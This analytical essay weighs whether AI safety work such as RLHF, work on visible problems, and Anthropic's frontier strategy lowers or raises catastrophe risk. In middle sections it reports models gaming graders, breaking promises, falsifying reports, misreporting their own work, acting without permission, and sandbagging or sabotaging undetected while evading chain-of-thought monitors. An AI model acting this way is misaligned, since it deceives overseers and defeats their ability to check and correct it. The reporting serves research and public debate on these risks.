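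They could even reverse it. Suppose that avoiding RLHF would have added four weeks to the early years, but that faster progress later would have taken three weeks from the most dangerous stage. If an extra early month reduces risk by 0.08 points and an extra late month reduces it by 2.9, gaining the early weeks removes 0.07 points of risk and losing the late weeks adds 2.0. Powerful AI would arrive a week later, but the world would still be worse off. The two values come from different models, so this is only an illustration, but on these numbers losing a single day from the late stage would outweigh the early gain.

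Ngo doubts that holding back stores up progress in this way, because doing something earlier usually lets people do more later. He says that people in the field used the overhang argument to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they preferred, whether algorithms, investment or public awareness, and each time assumed that something else would limit progress. Once enough people reason like this, nothing is left to limit it. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress would prevent a build-up of unused computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that build-up.

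One commenter on Ngo's essay replied that the argument was consistent with powerful AI coming sooner. The claim was only that the dangerous stage would last longer because fewer chips would exist when it began, even if AI systems sped up progress by improving their own software. Another commenter answered that this acceleration now looks likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip investment, which would be about the worst possible timing.

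The argument is therefore strongest if the growth of chip production doesn't depend on what happens in AI. If ChatGPT's success led companies to build more chips, RLHF helped create the surplus that Christiano hoped to avoid.

A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* agrees that pausing and then removing all limits would make a sudden jump more likely, but says nobody proposes to remove all limits. A regulator can lift a pause gradually. Critics of RLHF can't make the same reply, because if safety researchers had merely declined to develop it, nothing would have controlled how quickly companies adopted it once somebody else did.

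### The balance in retrospect

Ngo's essay, published in August 2026, is the most detailed attempt to trace what happened afterwards. Ngo finds that alignment researchers helped to build early chatbots at all three leading companies. At OpenAI, several worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make it more honest. A team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, moved to DeepMind and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented its language assistant as a way to study alignment.

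This history weakens the claim that others would have built RLHF at about the same time. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said of Sparrow that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". If the head of a leading AI company had to see it work first, companies without safety researchers might have taken longer to try it. They could still have managed with imitation instead, as Christiano expected.

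Ngo also thinks the promised benefits mostly didn't materialize. Christiano and his colleagues had justified RLHF as a first step towards better ways for people to supervise AI, but Ngo thinks that, to a first approximation, the next step "never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and neither made much progress. He says Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. If he is right, r was smaller than Christiano hoped.

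But Ngo thinks nobody can reliably work out what would have happened without the acceleration, so he doesn't claim to know that it was bad for the world. He complains that researchers with money and status at stake chose the counterfactuals that suited them. He gives Christiano some credit for publishing a defence, but finds it suspect that the defence left out the InstructGPT result.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising capable AI systems, disagreed in the discussion. He still considers RLHF the right first step. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or the human ratings alone produced the result. He thinks any real progress in alignment will make AI easier to sell, so RLHF's commercial value is far from decisive. He also notes that today's models mostly avoid causing havoc, though they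 could cause much more. He does not defend the overhang arguments, which he calls "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

Marks is defending his own line of work, though he says that evidence of bad consequences would give him reason to change it. His point about today's models is also hard to turn into a value for r, because developers now combine RLHF with other methods. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) covers RLHF alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Good behaviour in a current model could come from any part of this training, and it may not last as models become more capable.

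### Which projects the defence covers

Christiano rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wants researchers to show that a project addresses an important failure. He favours work on rare but very harmful errors, on questions where people can't easily check the answer, and on cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users. Under this test, the foundation's applicants would have to show that their models invent fewer facts, and also give a reason to think the same technique would help when nobody can check the facts.

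Christiano also wants researchers to create small, controlled examples of the failures they fear, such as a weak model that behaves well until it can cheat a weak overseer. One critic compared this to making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Another described a case in which researchers give a model an incentive to explore so that it will discover how to cheat, and in doing so the researchers find a better way to train capable models. Christiano replied that a weak model defeating a weak overseer does not make a takeover more likely, and that researchers need such examples to learn how to detect and correct the problem. He accepts the comparison with virus research for riskier experiments, such as training a model on tasks close to a dangerous capability. He would weigh the risks and benefits of each such experiment, with outside oversight because people tend to underestimate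 the risks of their own work.

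## The case that some safety research raises total risk

Critics of RLHF complained that it made AI models easier to sell. Safety research can also lead to powerful AI sooner, even if it makes models no more capable, by solving the problem that was keeping a company from releasing one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, made this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025).

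Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can readily see or understand it. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a blind spot that many people share. The argument has three premises:

1. Leaders hold back an AI system while it has safety problems that they can see.
2. Solving those visible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems, which leaders will not wait for.

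If all three are true, research on highly visible problems has little value and may do net harm.

### What leaders can and cannot see

When readers asked for examples of legible problems, Dai named models that help terrorists build biological weapons or openly say they want to cause human extinction. Most companies would not release such a model. Which problems are legible also depends on the company. Dai thought the problem most likely to hold up a release at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was "wokeness".

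Dai was reluctant to give examples of hidden problems because readers who couldn't see why a problem mattered would dismiss it. A follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), lists more than twenty. One is that AI could give some people enormous power, for example over future space colonies, and the power could corrupt their values. A perfectly obedient AI would not prevent this, since they get the power from its obedience. The post also lists the risks that AI systems might manipulate people without anyone intending it, and that AI might be too poor at philosophy to avoid catastrophic mistakes about what is valuable.

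One critic replied that most of these problems could wait, because people can work on the philosophy after developers build an AI that lets people correct it. But according to Dai's list, human moral views often grow out of competition for status, sometimes with frightening results, so the people correcting the AI might correct it in the wrong direction. If the critic is right, though, extra time before deployment does little to reduce the danger from these problems.

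### How the argument changes the calculation

If leaders always wait for a visible problem to be solved, it will be solved by the time they launch, whoever does the work. A project that solves it sooner removes no risk at launch, so its direct benefit, r, is zero. All that remains is the acceleration. If leaders would have launched anyway, the project removes the risk and accelerates nothing. With h as the chance that leaders would have waited, the net effect is

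N = (1 − h) × r − h × a × (m − b)

Here m counts only the hidden risk that a month of delay would remove.

Suppose the foundation's reliability project removes 0.2 points of risk if leaders would have launched regardless, and brings the launch forward by a week if they would have waited, with no other effect on the launch date. If m is 0.5 points and b is zero, the project does net harm when h is above about 63 percent. That threshold rises to 92 percent if m is 0.08 points and falls to 23 percent if m is 2.9 points.

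Those values of m came from estimates for safety research as a whole, so they are probably too high for hidden problems. Extra time helps with these problems only if somebody works on them, and Dai expects that problems hidden from leaders are often hidden from researchers and funders too. Working on them is more valuable because they are neglected, but until somebody does, a month of delay helps less.

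Dai also suggests that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, in which case short delays would reduce risk surprisingly little compared with long ones. Suppose two hidden problems each have an independent 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 75 percent. Solving one lowers the risk by 25 points, and then solving the other lowers it by 50. If researchers have time to solve only a few of many problems, losing one more week raises the risk only slightly. That weakens the case against any single small project, though many such projects together could use up the time researchers need.

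### Making a hidden problem visible

Dai thinks making hidden problems visible is the most important work, and almost as good as solving them. Once leaders understand a problem, they will delay deployment until it is solved, and more researchers may start working on it.

Some research on familiar problems could have the same effect. One reader pointed to studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. If attackers keep beating every defence, publishing that result could support a more cautious policy.

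Dai argues that further work on a problem can change from helpful to harmful as soon as leaders understand it, if other hidden problems remain. By this argument, a researcher who exposes a problem should then consider leaving it to others. One reader objected that understanding usually comes gradually, and that working on a partly visible problem may be a good way to help people see it.

Readers also disagreed about which problems are already visible. One reader thought many alignment researchers already choose their work in a similar way, and cited a 2023 talk by the researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris asked how to improve a company's alignment plan, assuming the company was already handling the problem as sensibly as it could. Alignment researchers may think executives still overlook many technical problems, in which case their work passes Dai's test. They may also expect these problems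 to become obvious as AI grows more capable, and think the best preparation is to have solutions ready.

Dai doubts that anyone can make every hidden problem understandable in time. An alternative is to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't treat a list of solved problems as proof of safety. Both approaches assume that leaders will slow down once they understand the danger.

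### Whether leaders wait

Several releases and contracts went ahead despite known faults. One of Dai's critics noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after an incident in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator METR found that the model cheated on test tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's detected cheating rate in one standard test setup was the highest METR had recorded for any public model.

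OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the company's first to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that the model had become harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Despite these known dangers, OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with stronger protections. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that access would initially be limited to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities.

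Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't quite safe enough, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

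This is good evidence that visible problems can delay a release. The faults resemble those the foundation's reliability project aims to fix. If researchers had already solved these problems, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 in October as planned.

The case only partly supports the premise. The Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls it a rare instance of a major developer dropping a new release over safety. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model whose faults customers wouldn't notice.

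OpenAI also cancelled a release without stopping development. It said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. One of Dai's readers pointed out that a catastrophe could begin during training or testing, before deployment. If companies keep building stronger models while they delay releases, solving a problem that delays a release may bring in revenue sooner without making powerful AI arrive much sooner.

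When a reader objected that companies often release models with obvious problems, Dai proposed a narrower version of the argument. It would apply only to problems that are likely to delay deployment, however visible they are. This version avoids the counterexamples but exempts a good deal of safety research from the argument.

Joe Carlsmith's work at Anthropic may be an example. Dai developed the argument while trying to explain a feeling of unease at the news that Carlsmith was joining the company to work on alignment. One critic replied that a mediocre document describing how a model should behave would be very unlikely to make Anthropic delay the model. On this view, without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, so h in the formula would be close to zero and only the direct benefit would remain.

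That critic also thinks the best time to work on a danger may be after it becomes visible, because researchers can then make faster progress by reproducing the problem in small experiments and testing solutions. Dai's comparison assumes that visible and hidden problems are equally easy to work on, which the critic thinks is rarely true.

### Whether to withhold plain improvements

John Wentworth, another participant in the discussion, is suspicious of any argument for withholding an obvious improvement because other people will respond badly to it. He says the standard reply is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to deal with the bad response itself, which here means the decision to deploy too soon. He doesn't necessarily endorse either reply.

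Dai answered that the same reasoning would justify making AI more capable. Most people eventually want AI that is both safe and powerful, so a capability researcher could also claim to be supplying the power and trust others to supply the safety. Wentworth thought the cases differed because capability research directly builds something dangerous, whatever anyone else decides. Dai replied that a theoretical advance builds nothing by itself, and that even a finished system does harm only if someone deploys it before it is safe or fails to secure it.

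Dai's answer shows that a fair calculation must include other people's responses to both kinds of research, but not that those responses are equally harmful. Better safety training at least makes the deployed model safer in one respect, while a more capable model may be more dangerous even if nobody changes their plans. Economists have used formal models to study the separate question of how strongly developers respond to added safety.

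Avoiding useful work for fear of its side effects can also do harm. One reader thinks this fear has kept alignment researchers from trying new, concrete ideas, and has slowed their progress more than it has slowed AI. Another replied that advances in dangerous capabilities seemed to have done more harm than the missed opportunities, but admitted that this would be hard to study without bias.

### When a fix makes hidden faults worse

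Wentworth's own objection to work on visible problems is that the ways people fix them often make the hidden ones worse. His main example is RLHF. This objection does not depend on how leaders respond.

Raters can penalise only the faults they notice. Training against those faults may remove them, or it may produce a model that avoids them only when someone is likely to check. Raters would give both models the same score. In the second case, people may trust a model that is still dangerous, and the direct benefit of the research could be negative.

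Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied a closely related problem called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers taught models that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

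They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotes and OpenAI's leaders preferred double quotes. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The documents never described AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured

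gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leaders prefer them)

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. The comparison requires teaching the model both the grader's preference and its users', because a model taught only the grader's might treat it as the users' preference too.

To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the gap identified that party. It usually did, but on three of four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the method.

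They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more on average. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two. The models' preferences between the other parties changed much less.

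In another experiment, the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
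| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The 9 percent figure shows how a fix could mislead. Before this extra training, the late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time. A developer who taught it that graders reward honesty would see a huge improvement, but it might disappear when the model did not expect to be graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model expects graders to reward. They cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

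This supports Wentworth's objection only indirectly. The o3 run was capability training, so it suggests that such training can create a weakness that a later safety fix might conceal, but it doesn't show that RLHF or any other safety method makes hidden faults worse. Most of the tests also used coding tasks, though the researchers take the result on falsified reports as evidence of a more general change. The versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a finished product would normally receive.

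GPT-6 Astra is a more direct example of how visible behaviour can improve while monitoring becomes harder. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But its chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

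Fewer flags could mean that the model behaved better, that the monitors missed more, or both. OpenAI stresses that the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it, and that its other tests also showed the model to be better aligned. Several things changed between the two models, including capability, training data and how OpenAI graded them during reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether the safety improvements made the model harder to monitor.

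### Comparing safety gains with capability gains

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed a form of Dai's worry, the objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies did not yet have a credible safety effort, but advised researchers to guard against the problem in future.

The main proposal was that safety research should improve safety by more than general progress would have anyway. Researchers would report how their methods change capability, which would help show whether the methods meet this standard. The most cautious researchers would look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged.

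This rule favours some versions of a safety goal over others. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right). Greater accuracy makes a model more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on honesty and calibration instead. They have similar doubts about training models on people's preferences across many tasks, as RLHF does, because people prefer smarter models.

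Some researchers argue that they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that plenty of other people are already making AI more capable. Safety researchers can use those advances when they arrive.

The rule would exclude much of the research that worries RLHF's critics, but it doesn't address Dai's argument. A method that reliably stops a model from helping to build biological weapons might add nothing to the model's capability, and so pass. But if the company was holding the model back because of that risk, the method would still lead to an earlier release. A funder would have to judge that effect separately.

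In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined models' results on standard capability tests into one score, then checked how closely results on existing safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement. Developers could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

More recently, the 2026 audit of agent benchmarks found that more capable models did worse on some kinds of safety. GPT-6.1 Astra also became more capable but less honest about its own actions. If general progress makes a problem worse, a method that only keeps the problem from growing improves on the default, so it could pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test even though the next model is no safer than the last.

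Neither score shows whether the model behaves well because it expects to be graded. The method used on o3 could help test this, but the researchers had to train 36 copies of each version of the model to compare all the coding preferences and parties. The foundation's applicants could run a smaller test on a model with public weights, as Højmark and colleagues did with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Applicants would need a leading company's cooperation to test one of its unreleased models.

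## Whether a safety-focused company at the frontier does more good than harm

Only a leading AI company can run such tests on its own unreleased models. This access is one reason some people who fear powerful AI help build it. The main example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. It now has more than 5,000 employees. It raised a record sum of more than $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

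Supporters believe that a careful company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that outsiders cannot, and that this outweighs its contribution to racing and acceleration. On this view, r in the identity N = r − a(m − b) has to include the company's influence on every other developer.

### What a frontier company can do

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". It hopes to push rivals into competing on safety too by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still make money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a defence of this strategy by Dario Amodei, who writes that it works far better from the frontier, so Anthropic has to build some of the most capable models to carry it out.

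Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, described three ways a safety-focused company at the frontier could do good in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The company can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, such as filters that make a model much harder to jailbreak. If its reputation for responsibility helps it hire, competitors who want the same people have to become more responsible. The company can also study how powerful models behave in use and publish its findings. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and said he was "not exactly a neutral party".

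He compares the first method to campaigns for farm animals. Activists funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to buy only cage-free eggs, and many agreed because the change was cheap and the protests were bad publicity. He thinks companies have kept perhaps half of those pledges, or more. He does not expect voluntary measures to make AI safe, which he thinks would require government rules that bind everyone. But the activists did not need to run a leading food company to put pressure on the industry, so the comparison supports looking for cheap safety measures more than it supports running a frontier company.

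### The world with and without Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic prompted Dai's argument, explained his decision in November 2025. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them:

- set good standards for the industry and press others to adopt them
- do alignment research on the most capable models and share the results
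- study alarming behaviour in models and demonstrate it to others
- switch to large-scale alignment research by AI systems at the right time
- argue for the right kinds of regulation and pauses
- understand the technical situation in detail and inform the public and policymakers
- raise the alarm at the right moment, if it comes to that.

Several of these would help to slow AI down, so Carlsmith does not think everyone who wants a slowdown should work outside the companies. But he is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing such things even if that would cripple its business.

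He weighs these benefits against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race, making powerful AI arrive sooner and deploying risky systems. His initial estimate is that the benefits are larger, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

As Carlsmith notes, the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company did not exist. Some might be making other developers more careful or advising governments. Gathering so many safety researchers in one company may also make them think alike and discourage them from criticising it. He counts this concentration among the reasons Anthropic might do more harm than good.

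He also puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks Anthropic itself could cause the disaster, and says no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He does not think AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks even people who care only about themselves would probably do better to wait at least a few years. Bostrom's timing model supports a wait that long only for some combinations of starting risk and research progress.

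Carlsmith thinks the only good reason to try to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway. The case for Anthropic therefore depends heavily on what its rivals would do without it.

### Whether rivals want to slow down

People who worry about AI often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if all the companies slowed down, but each gains by racing, whatever the others do. Karnofsky agrees that joining such a race would be wrong in the way littering is. But he thinks the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about AI, because too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the danger. He suspects others would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of creating the most successful business ever.

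Karnofsky expects that Anthropic's rivals would be pleased if it dropped out, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious researchers. If everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he thinks the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent, and progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the slower pace in itself, but thinks the overall result would be bad.

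Events in 2026 suggest that rivals are more willing to slow down together than Karnofsky thought, or at least more willing to say so. Of the 1,134 people who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI both signed. In September, chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

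His prediction about what would happen if only Anthropic left the race could still be right, since companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also keep going if one stopped. But his moral argument is weaker if rivals would join an agreement, because racing then looks more like littering. Anthropic can reply that it has asked for the means to stop. In June it said that the world should be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

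Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He attributed this to a theory that no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). Employees of any company can believe this about their own employer, and if employees at several companies do, none of those companies will want to stop.

### What the founders did before Anthropic

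One critic in the effective altruism movement, which many of Anthropic's early employees came from, argues that the company's founders sped up AI more than their safety work could make up for. Most of the argument is about their work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer when top university labs considered ten chips a luxury. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually.

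In January 2020, most of Anthropic's future founders published a paper on scaling laws, which predict how a language model improves as its size, training data and computing power increase. The critic says the paper showed competitors how to improve their own models. When OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 that June, DeepMind put more resources into similar models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same.

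Amodei's group argued that others would soon build such models anyway, and that getting ahead would give the group time to make the models safe before release. The critic answers that Google's leaders refused to invest heavily until ChatGPT alarmed them, and that Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

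If powerful AI also came three years sooner, risk would rise by about 3 percentage points at McAleese's rate, or by 18 points if each month sooner adds half a point. The critic thinks nobody can control such AI well enough to keep it safe, so no safety research could make up for this. The critic also says the piece is not a balanced analysis and leaves out good things Anthropic's staff have done.

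GPT-3 already existed when Anthropic began, so the harm from building it does not count against the decision to found the company. Building it is still relevant to assessing the founders' judgment. "Someone else will do it" was a doubtful excuse when Google was holding back, but it is more plausible today because several companies are competing to build the best model.

Amodei has said that Anthropic did not cause the acceleration around ChatGPT and that Google's reaction may have mattered ten times more than anything else. Carlsmith accepts that Amodei's work on early GPT models sped up AI, but thinks Anthropic later made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier. Some early investors seem to have understood this restraint as a commitment. Carlsmith distinguishes between giving up a sincere reluctance to push the frontier and breaking a promise not to, but says that if Anthropic did break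 a promise, people should trust its other safety commitments less.

### The pledge to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop building its tools if it believed their capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them, as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, explained. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility.

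Karnofsky's view of pausing suggests why a company might want it. Speaking for himself, he has said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what stopping could achieve, since governments and rivals might be persuaded to act by an announcement, or might laugh at it and carry on. This is a reasonable way to choose between actions, but it gives outsiders few commitments to hold the company to. Before the change, Carlsmith pointed out that companies can revise voluntary policies, and that this matters more as competition grows.

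The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, cited the February change when it organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its safety reputation to attract investors, employees and public support. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the nonprofit also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

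More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the RLHF researcher Geoffrey Irving. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and runs another AI company, while the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI campaign against the kind of development Anthropic does. Many others are professors with no obvious financial stake.

The signatories don't share a view of Anthropic's overall effect. Some want AI built as fast as possible, so they can hardly object to Anthropic speeding it up. A company can also be unsafe and still be better than whoever would replace it, though Mowshowitz thinks even the best of the alternatives may not be good enough.

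In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine complaints against Anthropic. Some were about its growth, including computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Others were about its weakened safety policy, a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the business decisions were ordinary and that the company could have handled the letter and the comment better.

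Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. The company had delayed a model called Mythos, put strict biological safeguards on its products and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. Such costs are evidence that the company cares about safety, though they don't show how much risk the measures removed.

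### Evidence on speed, imitation and law

A made-up example shows how much depends on Anthropic's influence over its rivals. Suppose four other developers each add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic, which is more careful, adds 1. Suppose Anthropic also brings powerful AI forward by three months, and each month adds another half a point. If a fifth company like the others would otherwise have taken its place, Anthropic is net positive if it lowers its rivals' combined risk by more than half a point, or about 6 percent. If nobody would have taken its place, it has to lower their risk by more than 2.5 points, or about 31 percent.

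Both sides accept that Anthropic speeds up AI to some extent. Karnofsky expects that progress would slow if safety-minded people stopped working on capabilities, and Carlsmith counts acceleration as a cost. They haven't measured how large the effect is. Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals show the scale of its effort, but if chips are scarce, other companies might have bought many of the same chips.

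There is also little evidence about how far Anthropic's practices have spread. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that rivals have similar safety frameworks, but that pressure from regulators could explain this equally well. It would be stronger evidence if competitors had adopted an expensive practice soon after Anthropic did, before any law required it. If rivals follow Anthropic, they may also copy it when it weakens its safety commitments. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker one that has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

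Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose safety information, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A federal bill drafted in June 2026 would adopt a similar transparency framework, so the state law may have had an effect beyond California. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argues that starting with transparency is too slow if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei believes.

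Anthropic has also proposed legislation that could have weakened the rules. In October, someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

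In December, Amodei admitted that the section on state law was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He has also said that the company will support mandatory testing, waiting periods and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states (*Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's conduct on the bills now before Congress will be better evidence than that promise.

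### One employee's effect

A person deciding whether to work at Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether the company should exist. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably net positive, but says his decision doesn't depend on that. He knows people who work on safety at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

To a first approximation, he writes, an employee adds to what the organisation already does, so joining a harmful one does harm. A particular job can be an exception. Suppose a company adds 2 percentage points of risk overall, and one of its safety researchers removes 0.01 points while bringing powerful AI forward by an hour. If bringing it forward by a month adds half a point of risk, an hour adds less than 0.001 points, so the researcher reduces risk on balance even though the company increases it.

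A full estimate would also count what the researcher could have achieved elsewhere, and much of Carlsmith's doubt comes from this. He adds that a job with good consequences might still be wrong to take, for instance if it means taking part in something nobody should be doing.

Such estimates are also hard to add up, as they were for RLHF. One safety researcher makes almost no difference to Anthropic's reputation, but hundreds of them may help it raise money and recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away. Each researcher could then be right that their own job does more good than harm, while the company as a whole does net harm. One critic rates Anthropic as more damaging than OpenAI because it gives people who fear AI a reason to keep quiet and accept its commercial goals, though the critic is very unsure of the relative size of the harm.

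Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that people would not mistake his joining Anthropic for an endorsement. He needs the company's approval only for public writing about his work there. When readers urged him to refuse shares in the company, he said he would accept them for now and keep reconsidering. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that concern for the value of his own shares hardly affected his judgment. A reader replied that people don't always notice what influences them.

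This conflict would matter most if stopping became the right choice. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day need to leave the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy and public alignment research. He wishes he were more confident that it would. Its shareholders would probably lose money if it left.

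## Whether developers respond to added safety by moving faster

If rivals copy Anthropic's safety measures, as its supporters hope, they may also decide that they can move faster. This would be risk compensation. When a technology becomes safer at any given speed, its users may choose to go faster, as drivers with better brakes might. Wei Dai's argument about visible problems is an informal version, in which fixing a fault leads a company to release its model sooner.

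Suppose a company's AI development adds 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk for each unit of speed. The company moves at speed 5, so the total risk is 10 percent. Researchers then find a way to halve the risk at every speed.

| Speed after the advance | Total risk | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
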